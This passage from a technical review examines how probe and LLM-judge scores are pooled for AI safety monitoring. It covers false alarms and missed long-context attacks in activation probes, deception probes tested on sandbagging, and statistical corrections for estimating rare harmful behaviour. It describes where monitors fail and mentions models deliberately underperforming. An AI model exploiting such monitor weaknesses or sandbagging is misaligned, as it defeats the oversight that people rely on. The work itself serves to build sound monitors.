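Both linear probes were trained the same way, by averaging scores over tokens. Changing only the scoring rule and its threshold turned a probe that missed nearly every long attack into one that caught nearly all of them but flagged about one harmless text in seven.

The attention probe has several heads, each with its own weights, and adds up their outputs. MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with its highest token score. As with the linear probe, taking the maximum reduced missed attacks but raised the false alarm rate, here to 44%. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no harmless texts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that it triggers too easily on long texts.

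The design they chose for further experiments, the rolling attention probe, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and reports the highest window. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to search about 2,500 designs. It arrived at solutions similar to MultiMax. Both approaches kept both kinds of error on long texts below 5%. Training an attention probe directly on long texts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. (AlphaEvolve's probes trained on short texts too, but the search used some long texts to judge its candidates.)

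The miss rates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest, because the number of attacks behind them is unclear. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 long attacks in one table of test data and 436 in their description of filtering out duplicates. Yet every rate in the miss-rate table, except the one for the probe trained on long texts, corresponds to a whole number of attacks out of 231. If 231 is the total, 1.73% is four missed attacks. This uncertainty doesn't affect the contrast between 99% and 2%.

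### Does noise explain the Gemini results?

Dilution and the rising maximum are possible explanations for the measured error rates. Kramár and colleagues suggest that MultiMax works by preventing dilution, but they didn't report how noisy the token scores were or how many tokens carried the signal, both of which are needed to test the explanation properly.

The errors go in the expected directions, but their sizes don't match what independent noise would produce. The moving-average probe flagged 1.01% of short harmless prompts. If those prompts had up to 10,000 tokens each, a text of 900,000 tokens would equal at least 90 of them. With independent noise, the probe would then flag at least 60% of the long texts, but it flagged 13.55%. Either the scores are strongly correlated, or a few kinds of prompt cause most of the false alarms and adding code to the others makes little difference.

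The text itself can also cause a high score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms on harmless discussions between experts, which contain many of the same terms as harmful requests. A longer text has more room for such terms, so its maximum score would tend to rise even without measurement noise.

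Their alternative averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows, so that one alarming word can't determine the result. In training, they also penalised uneven scores across the suspicious parts of harmless texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their probe detected 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier methods. The average of the eight highest windows still rises with text length, so a threshold set on one test set may not give the same false-alarm rate on longer texts.

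### Why does the maximum win in some tests and lose in others?

Fujikawa and Sato (2026) found in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* that maximum pooling was the best of seven methods for detecting false statements in long factual answers. This held for three models and two limits on answer length. On one model, whose longer answers averaged 922 tokens, maximum pooling reached an AUROC of 0.849 and mean pooling reached 0.728. On another, the scores were much closer, at 0.861 for maximum pooling and 0.851 for mean pooling.

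Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the reverse on short texts. They scored true and false answers, and positive and negative reviews, in three models. Taking the maximum score across tokens gave the lowest AUROC in all six combinations of model and task, 0.043 to 0.101 below using the last token's score. Taking the mean gave an AUROC within 0.016 of the last token's in all six.

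The signal may have been concentrated in a few tokens in the long answers and spread out in the short texts. How widely the signal is spread seems to matter in other studies. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe with its own pooling rule and found that attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best for recognising high-stakes conversations. They think the label often depends on context from every token. Max pooling came close on one medical dataset, where they suspect particular words indicated the stakes. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

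*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) provides more direct evidence of dilution. Averaging over a model's response gave an AUROC of 0.932, but averaging over all the tokens in the text lowered it to 0.853. Taking the maximum gave 0.885, and using the last token gave 0.952. None of these texts exceeded 512 tokens, so averaging can dilute a signal well before a text becomes long.

But the two conflicting studies also differ in how they trained their probes. Sadeghi and Becker calculated a direction from activations at the last token, then applied it to every token and took the maximum score. They attribute the loss to this mismatch, because activations at earlier tokens have a different mean and spread. A direction calculated from averaged activations and scored with the maximum never beat the last token either, but they didn't test a direction fitted to individual tokens at all positions.

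Fujikawa and Sato trained their detector with the maximum as part of the model, and they took it over features rather than probe scores. A small network turns each token's activation into 256 features, the detector takes the maximum of each feature over all tokens, and a linear layer combines these maximums. One feature can therefore pick up evidence at the start of an answer and another at the end.

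In Fujikawa and Sato's experiment on short answers to questions, the order of feature extraction and pooling affected which pooling method worked better. When they extracted features before pooling, taking the maximum worked better than taking the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they pooled the raw activations first and extracted features afterwards, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the 12. The answers were the same in both versions, so the spread of the signal over tokens can't explain the reversal.

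An older result from image recognition may explain this. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, reports theoretical work which found that maximum pooling suits very sparse features, as features often are after a rectifier. Fujikawa and Sato's features pass through a rectifier, so a token without a feature can contribute exactly zero instead of noise. This would keep the maximum low when no token has the feature.

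The Gemini results also suggest, though less consistently, that training matters. When Kramár and colleagues used MultiMax in training as well as in scoring, the false alarm rate on long harmless texts was 7.76%, compared with 43.97% for the attention-trained version. With 20 heads, however, it was 82.14%. Each extra head adds a noise floor that rises with text length, while the scatter of the total grows only with the square root of the number of heads if their noise is independent. More heads could therefore make a probe more sensitive to length.

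The spread of the signal and the mismatch in training probably both contribute. Both factors differ between the study of long answers and the study of short texts, so comparing the two studies can't separate their effects. In the study of long answers, two of the three models had only 69 and 35 training answers with false statements at the higher length limit, and the prompts also changed with the limit. The growing advantage of the maximum on one model may therefore not come from length.

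### A template that had opposite effects

A 2026 test of deception probes shows that results can depend strongly on pooling. The experimenter trained linear probes on role-playing dialogues and applied them to sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. In an earlier experiment on five models, the probes had usually scored deceptive answers lower than honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273.

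The follow-up used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 912 answers. It kept each answer's original label but replaced the text with a fixed sentence that stated only the option the model had selected.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original answers | AUROC with the fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter had chosen the four-token window using another Llama model and fixed the comparison before running this test. Correcting a mistake in how the training dialogues continued the model's replies reduced the difference to 0.395.

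This result shows that the probe's performance depends on the pooling rule, but not that noise causes bias. The experimenter trained a separate probe for each pooling rule, so the weights changed as well as the tokens. Using the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning and changed the position of its answer. Dilution by random noise would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so it can't by itself produce 0.221. The probe must have been responding to some systematic difference between the answers.

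That difference may have little to do with deception. Knowing which dataset a question came from was enough to predict the label with an AUROC of 0.946, although the same pattern of opposite changes appeared within each dataset. The confirmation also comes from a single model, and in an exploratory test on a model from Google's Gemma family, the fixed sentence had almost no effect under whole-response pooling. Reporting only the layer, probe type and AUROC omits the pooling method, which can reverse the apparent effect of an edit.

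### Matching baselines and thresholds to length

A difference in length can make maximum pooling look accurate when there is no signal. Suppose the harmful texts in a test have 1,000 tokens each, the harmless ones have 100, and every score is independent noise from the same distribution. When one harmful text is compared with one harmless text, the highest of their 1,100 scores is equally likely to fall on any token, so it falls in the harmful text 1,000 times out of 1,100. The AUROC is therefore 0.91, whereas it would be 0.5 if the texts had equal length.

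The simplest protection is to compare texts of similar length. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for pooling rules, keeps its paired passages within 25 tokens of each other in length. It includes both concepts that run through a whole passage, such as an academic tone, and concepts carried by a few words, such as hedging. Researchers can therefore study the effect of how widely a concept is spread through a passage without differences in length interfering.

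A deployed monitor has to score texts of different lengths, but its threshold can depend on length. One way to set the threshold is to sort harmless texts into bands by length, score them with the same pooling rule as in deployment, and use the score that only 1% of the texts in each band exceed. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the noise or the correlation between tokens.

Each band needs enough independent harmless examples to set its threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that 59 are needed for 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless cases will exceed the threshold. The threshold is the highest of the 59 scores, and 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 examples per band. Pieces cut from one long document don't count as separate examples, because they are not independent.

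Matching the threshold to text length controls false alarms but can't recover a signal that the pooling rule has lost. The next table shows the calculated share of harmful texts that a monitor would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate when ten adjacent tokens carry a signal of 2σ and the noise is independent.

| Pooling rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 37% | 2% |
| Maximum | 36% | 4% |
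| Rolling window of ten | 99% | 94% |

For the maximum, keeping false alarms at 1% on long texts means raising the threshold from 3.72σ to 4.75σ, where the monitor flags only 4% of the harmful ones. At 3.72σ, it would flag 76% of the long harmful texts, but also 63% of the harmless ones.

The window does well here because its width matches the length of the signal, which a researcher usually won't know in advance. Trying several widths and keeping the highest score makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a high score, as does picking the best of many layers, so the harmless texts used to set the threshold have to go through the same search. They also have to resemble the texts that the monitor will be used on, because a threshold set on long novels may give far too many false alarms on source code of the same length.

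## Does it matter whether repeated classifier scores are averaged as probabilities, log-odds or votes?

Researchers also combine several scores of the same item, which may come from repeated calls to one judge, differently worded prompts or different classifiers. They can average the probabilities, average the log-odds and apply the sigmoid to the result, or count yes-or-no verdicts. These methods estimate different quantities, so the same number can be an unbiased estimate of one and a badly biased estimate of another.

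Suppose that the log-odds a judge gives to "unsafe" vary with the wording of its instructions, following a bell curve with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. With unlimited readings, a researcher would get these results:

| Method | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.068 | The chance of an "unsafe" verdict when both the wording and the verdict are random |
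| Average the log-odds, then apply the sigmoid | 0.018 | The probability for a typical wording |
| Count the readings above 0.5 | 0.023 | The share of wordings that make "unsafe" the likelier verdict |
| Take the majority verdict | Safe | Whether a typical wording makes "unsafe" the likelier verdict |

If the wording only adds noise to a fixed log-odds, averaging the log-odds first gives the right answer, and 0.068 is almost four times too high. But 0.068 is correct for someone who wants to know how often the judge will flag this answer in use, with its wording chosen at random. It would also be the right kind of average if each score came from a different sampled answer, because some answers really are more dangerous than others. (Estimating how common a behaviour is across many items also requires a correction for classifier errors.)

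Averaging probabilities or log-odds does not accumulate evidence. If two classifiers with independent errors each give a probability of 0.8, starting from even odds, adding their log-odds gives the correct combined probability of 0.94, while either average gives 0.8. Adding log-odds would be a mistake for repeated calls to one judge, though, because most of the evidence in each call is the same.

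### Correcting for the sigmoid

Bell-curve noise in the log-odds pulls the average probability towards 0.5. The usual approximation for its size is

$$E[\text{sigmoid}(x)] \approx \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}}\right)$$

This approximation comes from replacing the sigmoid with a rescaled version of the normal cumulative distribution function Φ, whose average under Gaussian noise has an exact formula. The two curves match well in the middle but have different tails. Far below zero, the sigmoid is almost an exponential, so the average is closer to $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$.

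| Mean and standard deviation of log-odds | Sigmoid of the mean | True average | Usual approximation | Exponential approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.269 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.607 |
| −4 and 2 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.135 |
| −8 and 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 | 0.0068 | 0.0025 |

The usual approximation is therefore about three times too high in the last row, and rare dangerous behaviours are likely to produce scores in that range. Computing the average numerically avoids the problem.

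Both approximations also assume that the log-odds follow a bell curve. If one reading in five has log-odds of 0 and the rest have −5, the mean is still −4 and the standard deviation still 2, but the average probability is 0.105. If one in five has −8 and the rest have −3, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the average probability is 0.038. A researcher who knows only the mean and standard deviation can't tell these cases apart.

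### When one reading decides the average

When probabilities are small, their mean depends mostly on a few high readings. In the example with a mean log-odds of −4, about three quarters of the readings are below the average probability of 0.068, and the highest sixth accounts for about 70% of that average. A small sample often misses the high readings, so its mean is often too low, even though its expected value is correct. With 20 readings, the standard error is 0.028, and a single reading of 0.9 adds 0.045 to the mean.

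One very low reading can largely determine a mean of log-odds. If four classifiers give a probability of 0.5 and a fifth gives one in a million, the mean probability is 0.40, but averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.059.

A reading of exactly 0 or 1 is worse still, because its log-odds are infinite. Software can produce such values by accident. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies the moral values expressed in text, gets its probabilities from a model's 20 most likely tokens. If the opposite label isn't among them, the chosen label gets a probability of exactly 1. One such reading would make the average log-odds infinite, whatever the other readings were.

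The usual remedy is to limit how close a probability can get to 0 or 1, but the result then depends on the limit chosen. With four readings of 0.5 and one of 0, the pooled probability is 0.20 if the limit is one in a thousand, 0.059 if it is one in a million and 0.004 if it is one in a trillion.

The same shortcut can be harmless when nobody averages the log-odds. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own answers to maths problems. Using only the 20 most likely tokens changed the AUROC of the judges' probabilities by less than 0.0001. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a few extreme values can't distort it much.

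Averaging log-odds is the two-label case of logarithmic pooling. When judges rate answers on a scale, logarithmic pooling raises each judge's probability for a rating to a power that sets the judge's weight, multiplies the results across judges, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across ratings. Arithmetic pooling averages the probabilities instead. Under logarithmic pooling, a single judge that gives a rating almost no probability can pull the pooled probability of that rating close to zero, even if that judge is the least accurate on the panel.

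In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) pooled six small judges in this way on ten combinations of dataset and rating scale. They measured rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order.

| Method | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool with equal weights | 0.304 |
| Best single judge | 0.341 |
| Logarithmic pool with learned weights | 0.383 |

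The equally weighted panel did worse than its best member, although the comparison favours the single judge because the best one was picked separately for each combination. The learned weights vary from answer to answer, so the system can give a judge less weight where it is unreliable. Their advantage over the best single judge was too uncertain to establish on the ten combinations, but it was clearer on an expanded set of 16.

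These results are consistent with weak judges gaining a veto, but they don't isolate that effect, because a weak judge would also harm an arithmetic pool. Liu and colleagues also describe logarithmic pooling as often the stronger of the two methods because it rewards agreement.

### Majority votes and single alarms

Suppose a judge flags a typical harmless item in 1% of calls and one particular item in 30% of calls. The difference is large, but a majority vote usually misses it. The table shows how often several rules would flag each kind of item if the calls were independent.

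| Rule | Item with a 30% flag rate | Harmless item with a 1% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 30% | 1% |
| Majority of 21 calls | 2.6% | Almost never |
| Any of 20 calls | 99.9% | 18% |
| At least 3 of 21 calls | 97% | 0.12% |

The majority rule tests whether the flag rate is above 50%, which is the wrong threshold if harmless items have a rate of 1%. Requiring only one flag detects the item but makes false alarms 18 times as common. Requiring three works much better here than either rule. An auditor can also report the share of calls that raised a flag, which is an unbiased estimate of the flag rate, and choose a threshold later.

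The last column assumes that every harmless item has the same 1% flag rate. In Ayyagari's tests, disagreements between repeated calls were concentrated in a minority of comparisons, so false alarms may be concentrated too. If the judge flags a tenth of harmless items in 10% of calls and never flags the rest, the average rate is still 1%. Compared with a uniform rate, the any-of-20 rule then flags fewer harmless items (9%), but the three-flag rule flags about 30 times as many (3.5%). The threshold therefore has to be set using repeated calls on real harmless items.

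Taking more votes can also make a wrong verdict more likely. If a judge reaches the right verdict on an item in 40% of calls, the majority verdict from 21 calls is right only 17% of the time.

A similar any-of-n rule applies to the parts of a text. A summary counts as faithful to its source only if the source supports every sentence, so if faithful sentences are labelled 1 and unfaithful ones 0, the summary's label should be the minimum of its sentence labels. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human annotators follow this rule when they give a whole summary one label. The researchers had five language models label each sentence, then compared the mean and the minimum of these labels with the human label.

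On two of the four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. On one of these, HaluEval, the correlation for the largest judge was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, the mean did better for only three judges. The annotators seem to have accepted some summaries because most of the sentences were correct.

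Noisy sentence labels could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of supported sentences independently, a fully supported summary of eight sentences would have a 57% chance of looking unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by checking a sample of the judges' labels by hand. The error rates were too low, by their calculation, for noise to explain the result. They also reviewed sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that humans had labelled faithful, and confirmed 50% to 89% of them as errors, depending on the benchmark. The samples were small, with 10 to 28 sentences per benchmark.

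The "averaging bias" in the title therefore concerns how people combine sentences, not repeated readings. It still affects anyone who uses such human labels to choose a pooling rule. A classifier that averages over sentences can match them better than one that applies the strict definition, because the labels contain the same mistake.

### Scores that pile up near 0 and 1

Moving from a probability of 0.99 to 0.999 changes the log-odds as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.91. So when most scores are close to 0 or 1 (called saturation), large differences in log-odds become tiny differences in probability and barely affect the average probability.

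Gulati and Wunder found that their judges were heavily saturated, with 68% to 96% of probabilities within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and dataset. Many scores were tied, but no single tie included more than 5% of a judge's answers on a dataset, so most of the ranking survived. Reducing each probability to a yes-or-no verdict lost much more of the ranking and lowered the AUROC by 0.15 to 0.29. One judge's AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.582.

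Repeating the calls recovers the lost detail slowly. If a judge samples its verdict from its probabilities, 100 calls would produce an average of one "no" when the probability of "yes" is 0.99, and 0.1 when it is 0.999. Reading the probability directly takes far fewer calls, if the judge's provider makes it available.

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) shows that the choice of scale can change a later result. Weon and Kang studied automatic scores for how well a sentence answers a question. They used regression to predict each score from surface features, such as length and shared words, and subtracted the prediction, which is called residualization. They then measured how much the AUROC rose on examples where surface features alone gave the wrong answer.

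| Dataset | Gain using log-odds | Gain using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 0.181 | 0.101 |
| ASNQ | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| TriviaQA | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.126 |
| DuoRC | 0.056 | 0.022 |

Converting log-odds to probabilities doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't affect the AUROC by itself. The results differ because the subtraction comes after the conversion, when the sigmoid has already compressed the extreme scores. Weon and Kang conclude that the probability scale compresses the gains. Saturation is a likely reason, but TriviaQA barely changed, and testing this directly would require comparing how many scores in each dataset lie near 0 or 1. Despite the gains, subtraction lowered the AUROC on each full dataset on both scales.

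One way to keep the detail is to calculate with log-odds and use probabilities only for display. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does this when selecting test scenarios that look like real use. It selects scenarios using scores on a logarithmic scale, but gives the models that revise the scenarios only coarse descriptions of values near 0 or 1, because those models tend to misread the trailing digits.

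However, averaging log-odds isn't always the safer choice. It gives a lot of weight to the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, which may reflect a judge's overconfidence more than any property of the answer.

### What repeated calls add

Lail and Markham (2026) measured how much averaging repeated scores from the same LLM judge improves its accuracy in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three worse ones, and the judge gave every answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. With one call per answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the correct answer the highest score on 71.7% of questions. Averaging eight calls per answer raised this to 81.5%, and most of the improvement came from the first three calls.

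Part of that gain comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie as a mistake, and ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If every tie were between the correct answer and one other, settling ties by coin toss would reduce the gain from 10 percentage points to about 2. The gain would be larger than 2 points if some ties left out the correct answer.

The judge's randomness helps break ties. An answer that scores 7 and 8 about equally often will average about 7.5 over many calls, which separates it from one that always scores 7. A perfectly repeatable judge would return the same whole number each time, so the tie would remain.

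Smaller models improved more but still scored lower than the full model. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 gained 19.1 points with eight calls and reached 71.4%, roughly what the full model scored with one call. The middle version reached 79.2%.

Changing the instructions can correct some of the mistakes that remain after repeated calls. Adding one sentence about what mattered for the type of question, such as correct reasoning in mathematics, raised the full model's accuracy with eight calls from 81.5% to 83.6%.

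### Panels and shared errors

Different judges are less likely to make the same mistakes than repeated calls to one judge, but a panel doesn't remove every bias. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, show that the bias from judges that fail in a consistent direction stays the same however large the panel is. For example, software may record a score of zero when it can't read a judge's reply. If this happens to 10% of the scores for an answer whose true score is 3, the panel's average will be 2.7 whether it has ten judges or ten thousand.

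Across their 13 judges, an average of 0.6% of replies were unreadable on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge on prompts in several languages. Most of their tests used artificial failures at much higher rates, up to 50%, so the large improvements they report apply to unusually unreliable panels of judges.

Judges also share errors. Acharya and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges, measured on yes-or-no indicators used in their error bound. If the errors in the scores themselves had a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges' scores would reduce the scatter to 82% of a single judge's, and averaging 13 would reduce it to 73%. No panel, however large, could get below 71%, which is the scatter from averaging two independent judges.

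The result also depends on how judges express confidence. Suppose one judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 and two others give it 0.4. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.60, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.78, and a majority vote gives "safe". Unlike voting, which counts every judge equally, averaging gives more influence to judges that use extreme probabilities, whether or not they are more accurate.

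Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who can we trust?* for judges that compare two texts at a time. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a quality score *s* and sets the probability that text *i* beats text *j* to sigmoid(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*). They proved that fitting the model to every judge's probabilities gives the same ranking as averaging those probabilities across judges and then fitting the model.

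If the probabilities fit the model perfectly, votes and probabilities produce the same ranking. Real judges can be inconsistent, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For some qualities, a single judge's votes ranked the texts better than its probabilities did, which Qian and colleagues attribute to such inconsistencies. Their method estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone, and it ranked texts better than plain averaging. The estimate depends partly on how well a judge fits the panel's shared ranking, so an error that most judges share could make them seem reliable.

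Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. The median can tolerate consistent failures in just under half of the panel, whereas a single extreme score can move the mean by any amount. The mean is better when the errors are only bell-curve noise.

For yes-or-no scores, the median is the majority verdict, so taking the median also discards minority flags. If three judges out of ten flag an answer because only they recognise a rare danger, the median verdict is still "no flag", just as it would be if those three judges were broken. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, and has to check the flagged answers or test the judges on examples with known labels.

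## How far off is the measured rate of a rare behaviour when the classifier makes errors?

Testing a classifier on examples with known labels measures its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless answers it passes. An auditor needs both to estimate how often a model misbehaves, because when the behaviour is rare, the share of answers the classifier flags can be many times the true rate.

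### From the true rate to the flagged share

Suppose that a fraction θ of a model's answers are harmful. The judge flags a harmful answer with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and a harmless one with a probability of 1 − specificity. The expected flagged share is therefore

$$p = \theta\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

$$p = J\theta + (1-\text{specificity}), \qquad J = \text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

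Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often.

The measured rate is a straight-line function of the true rate, unlike the response curves for squares and absolute values, which bend near zero. The line starts at 1 − specificity instead of zero and rises by only J for each unit of true rate. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of p more precise but changes neither the starting point nor the slope. Combining repeated judge calls on each answer gives a verdict with a different sensitivity and specificity, and the same formula applies to that verdict.

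A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 has a J of 0.89. If 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge flags 1.09% of all answers. If a later version of the model gives harmful answers twice as often, the flagged share rises by only 8%, to 1.18%. With a million answers, the standard error of the first figure is only 0.01 percentage points, so an auditor would be very confident in a figure about eleven times the true rate.

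The rise is also hard to detect. The auditor would need about 113,000 answers from each version for the difference between the two flagged shares to reach twice its standard error. With a perfect classifier, about 12,000 from each would be enough.

The bias changes direction at higher rates, where missed cases outnumber false alarms and the flagged share is too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, which is 9.1% for this judge.

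### Solving for the true rate

If the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the straight line is easy to invert:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the audit above, it gives (0.0109 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

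In practice the auditor has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of examples labelled by people and scored by the judge. With 200 harmless examples, the standard error of the estimated specificity is √(0.99 × 0.01/200), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is seven times the rate the auditor is looking for. The judge will raise two false alarms on average among those 200 examples, and the corrected rate depends almost entirely on the actual number. The next table gives the possible results, assuming the auditor knows the sensitivity exactly and has unlimited answers to score.

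| False alarms among 200 harmless examples | Chance | Corrected rate (true rate 0.10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1.21% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 18% | −0.46% |
| 4 or more | 14% | −1.04% or lower |

About a third of calibration sets would give a negative rate, because the judge raised more false alarms on them than it does on average. Setting negative estimates to zero brings back an upward bias, as it does for squared lengths. The estimates would then average 0.37%, almost four times the true rate, instead of close to 0.1%. Lee and colleagues truncate their confidence intervals to between 0 and 1, which is harmless when reporting a single audit.

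The auditor would need about 50,000 harmless examples to bring the standard error down to half of the true rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less than errors in specificity. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.80 when it is really 0.90 gives an estimated rate of 0.11%, while assuming a specificity of 0.98 when it is really 0.99 gives −1.04%. Most of the calibration effort should therefore go to harmless examples. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about 29 harmless examples for each harmful one here, but it uses the flagged share in place of the unknown true rate, which is a poor substitute when most flags are false alarms. Minimising their variance formula with the true rate gives about 330 to one.

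Whatever the behaviour's true rate, a small J magnifies errors because the correction divides by it. With J = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. If J is itself uncertain, its estimate can be close to zero or even negative, which makes the corrected rate meaningless.

### Starting from human labels instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) approaches the problem from the other side. It begins with human labels, which are unbiased but few, and uses the classifier to reduce their scatter. The refined version, PPI++, has four steps:

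1. Draw m of the model's answers at random, have people label them, and calculate the share that are harmful, Ȳ.
2. Run the classifier on the same m answers and record the share it flags, p̂_cal.
3. Run the classifier on a much larger number n of other answers from the same model and record that share, p̂_test.
4. Add a multiple λ of the difference between the two flagged shares to the human estimate.

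$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

If the labelled sample happened to contain unusually many flagged answers, it probably also contained unusually many harmful ones, and the last step corrects for that. Both flagged shares have the same expected value, so for any fixed λ the adjustment averages to zero and the estimate stays unbiased, even with a terrible classifier. The original PPI sets λ to 1. PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write as

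$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\theta(1-\theta)J}{p(1-p)}$$

In practice the researcher estimates λ from the data, which can introduce a small bias.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is the same formula with the multiplier λ set to 1/J. In the example audit, 1/J is 1.12, but the best multiplier is 0.08 because the judge's flags are mostly false alarms and should get little weight. The next table compares how many human labels each method needs for the same precision, relative to using human labels alone. I assumed randomly chosen labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

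| Method | Labels needed at a true rate of 0.1% | Labels needed at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | 1 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| PPI | 10 | 0.17 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 12.6 | 0.20 |

When the true rate is 30%, using the judge reduces the human labelling needed by about five sixths. At a true rate of 0.1%, the reduction is at most 7%, and two of the methods do far worse than human labels alone. Getting the standard error down to half of that 0.1% rate would take about 4,000 human-labelled answers without the judge and about 3,700 with PPI++. With only 200 random answers, there is an 82% chance that none is harmful, in which case PPI++ estimates both λ and the rate as zero.

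Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge can beat human labels only if both exceed about 0.85 and the true rate is in a band around 50%. At a true rate of 0.1%, both would have to be about 0.999. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough at any true rate, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

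An auditor can get a much better estimate by choosing which answers people label. In the example, about 8% of the flagged answers are truly harmful. Labelling 200 random flagged answers would measure that share with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Multiplying the share by the 1.09% of answers that are flagged gives the rate of harmful answers that the judge caught. Dividing by the sensitivity then gives the total rate, 0.10% with a standard error of 0.024 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the specificity, but it needs a trustworthy sensitivity because nobody has looked at the answers that the judge passed. Chen and colleagues sketch a more general formula that weights each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which would let an auditor label a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones.

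### How the corrections performed in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. The 95% intervals around the raw flagged share almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the errors cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested. The corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and covered the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits.

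Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 answers, judges with sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8, and an average of 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Every correction had less bias than the raw share, although Rogan–Gladen still had considerable bias with 20 labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, so the simulations did not test rare behaviours.

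They also used real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with two judges and only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The results below are for the 90% intervals across 1,000 random splits.

| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27–30 points |
| PPI | Somewhat above 90% | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 points |

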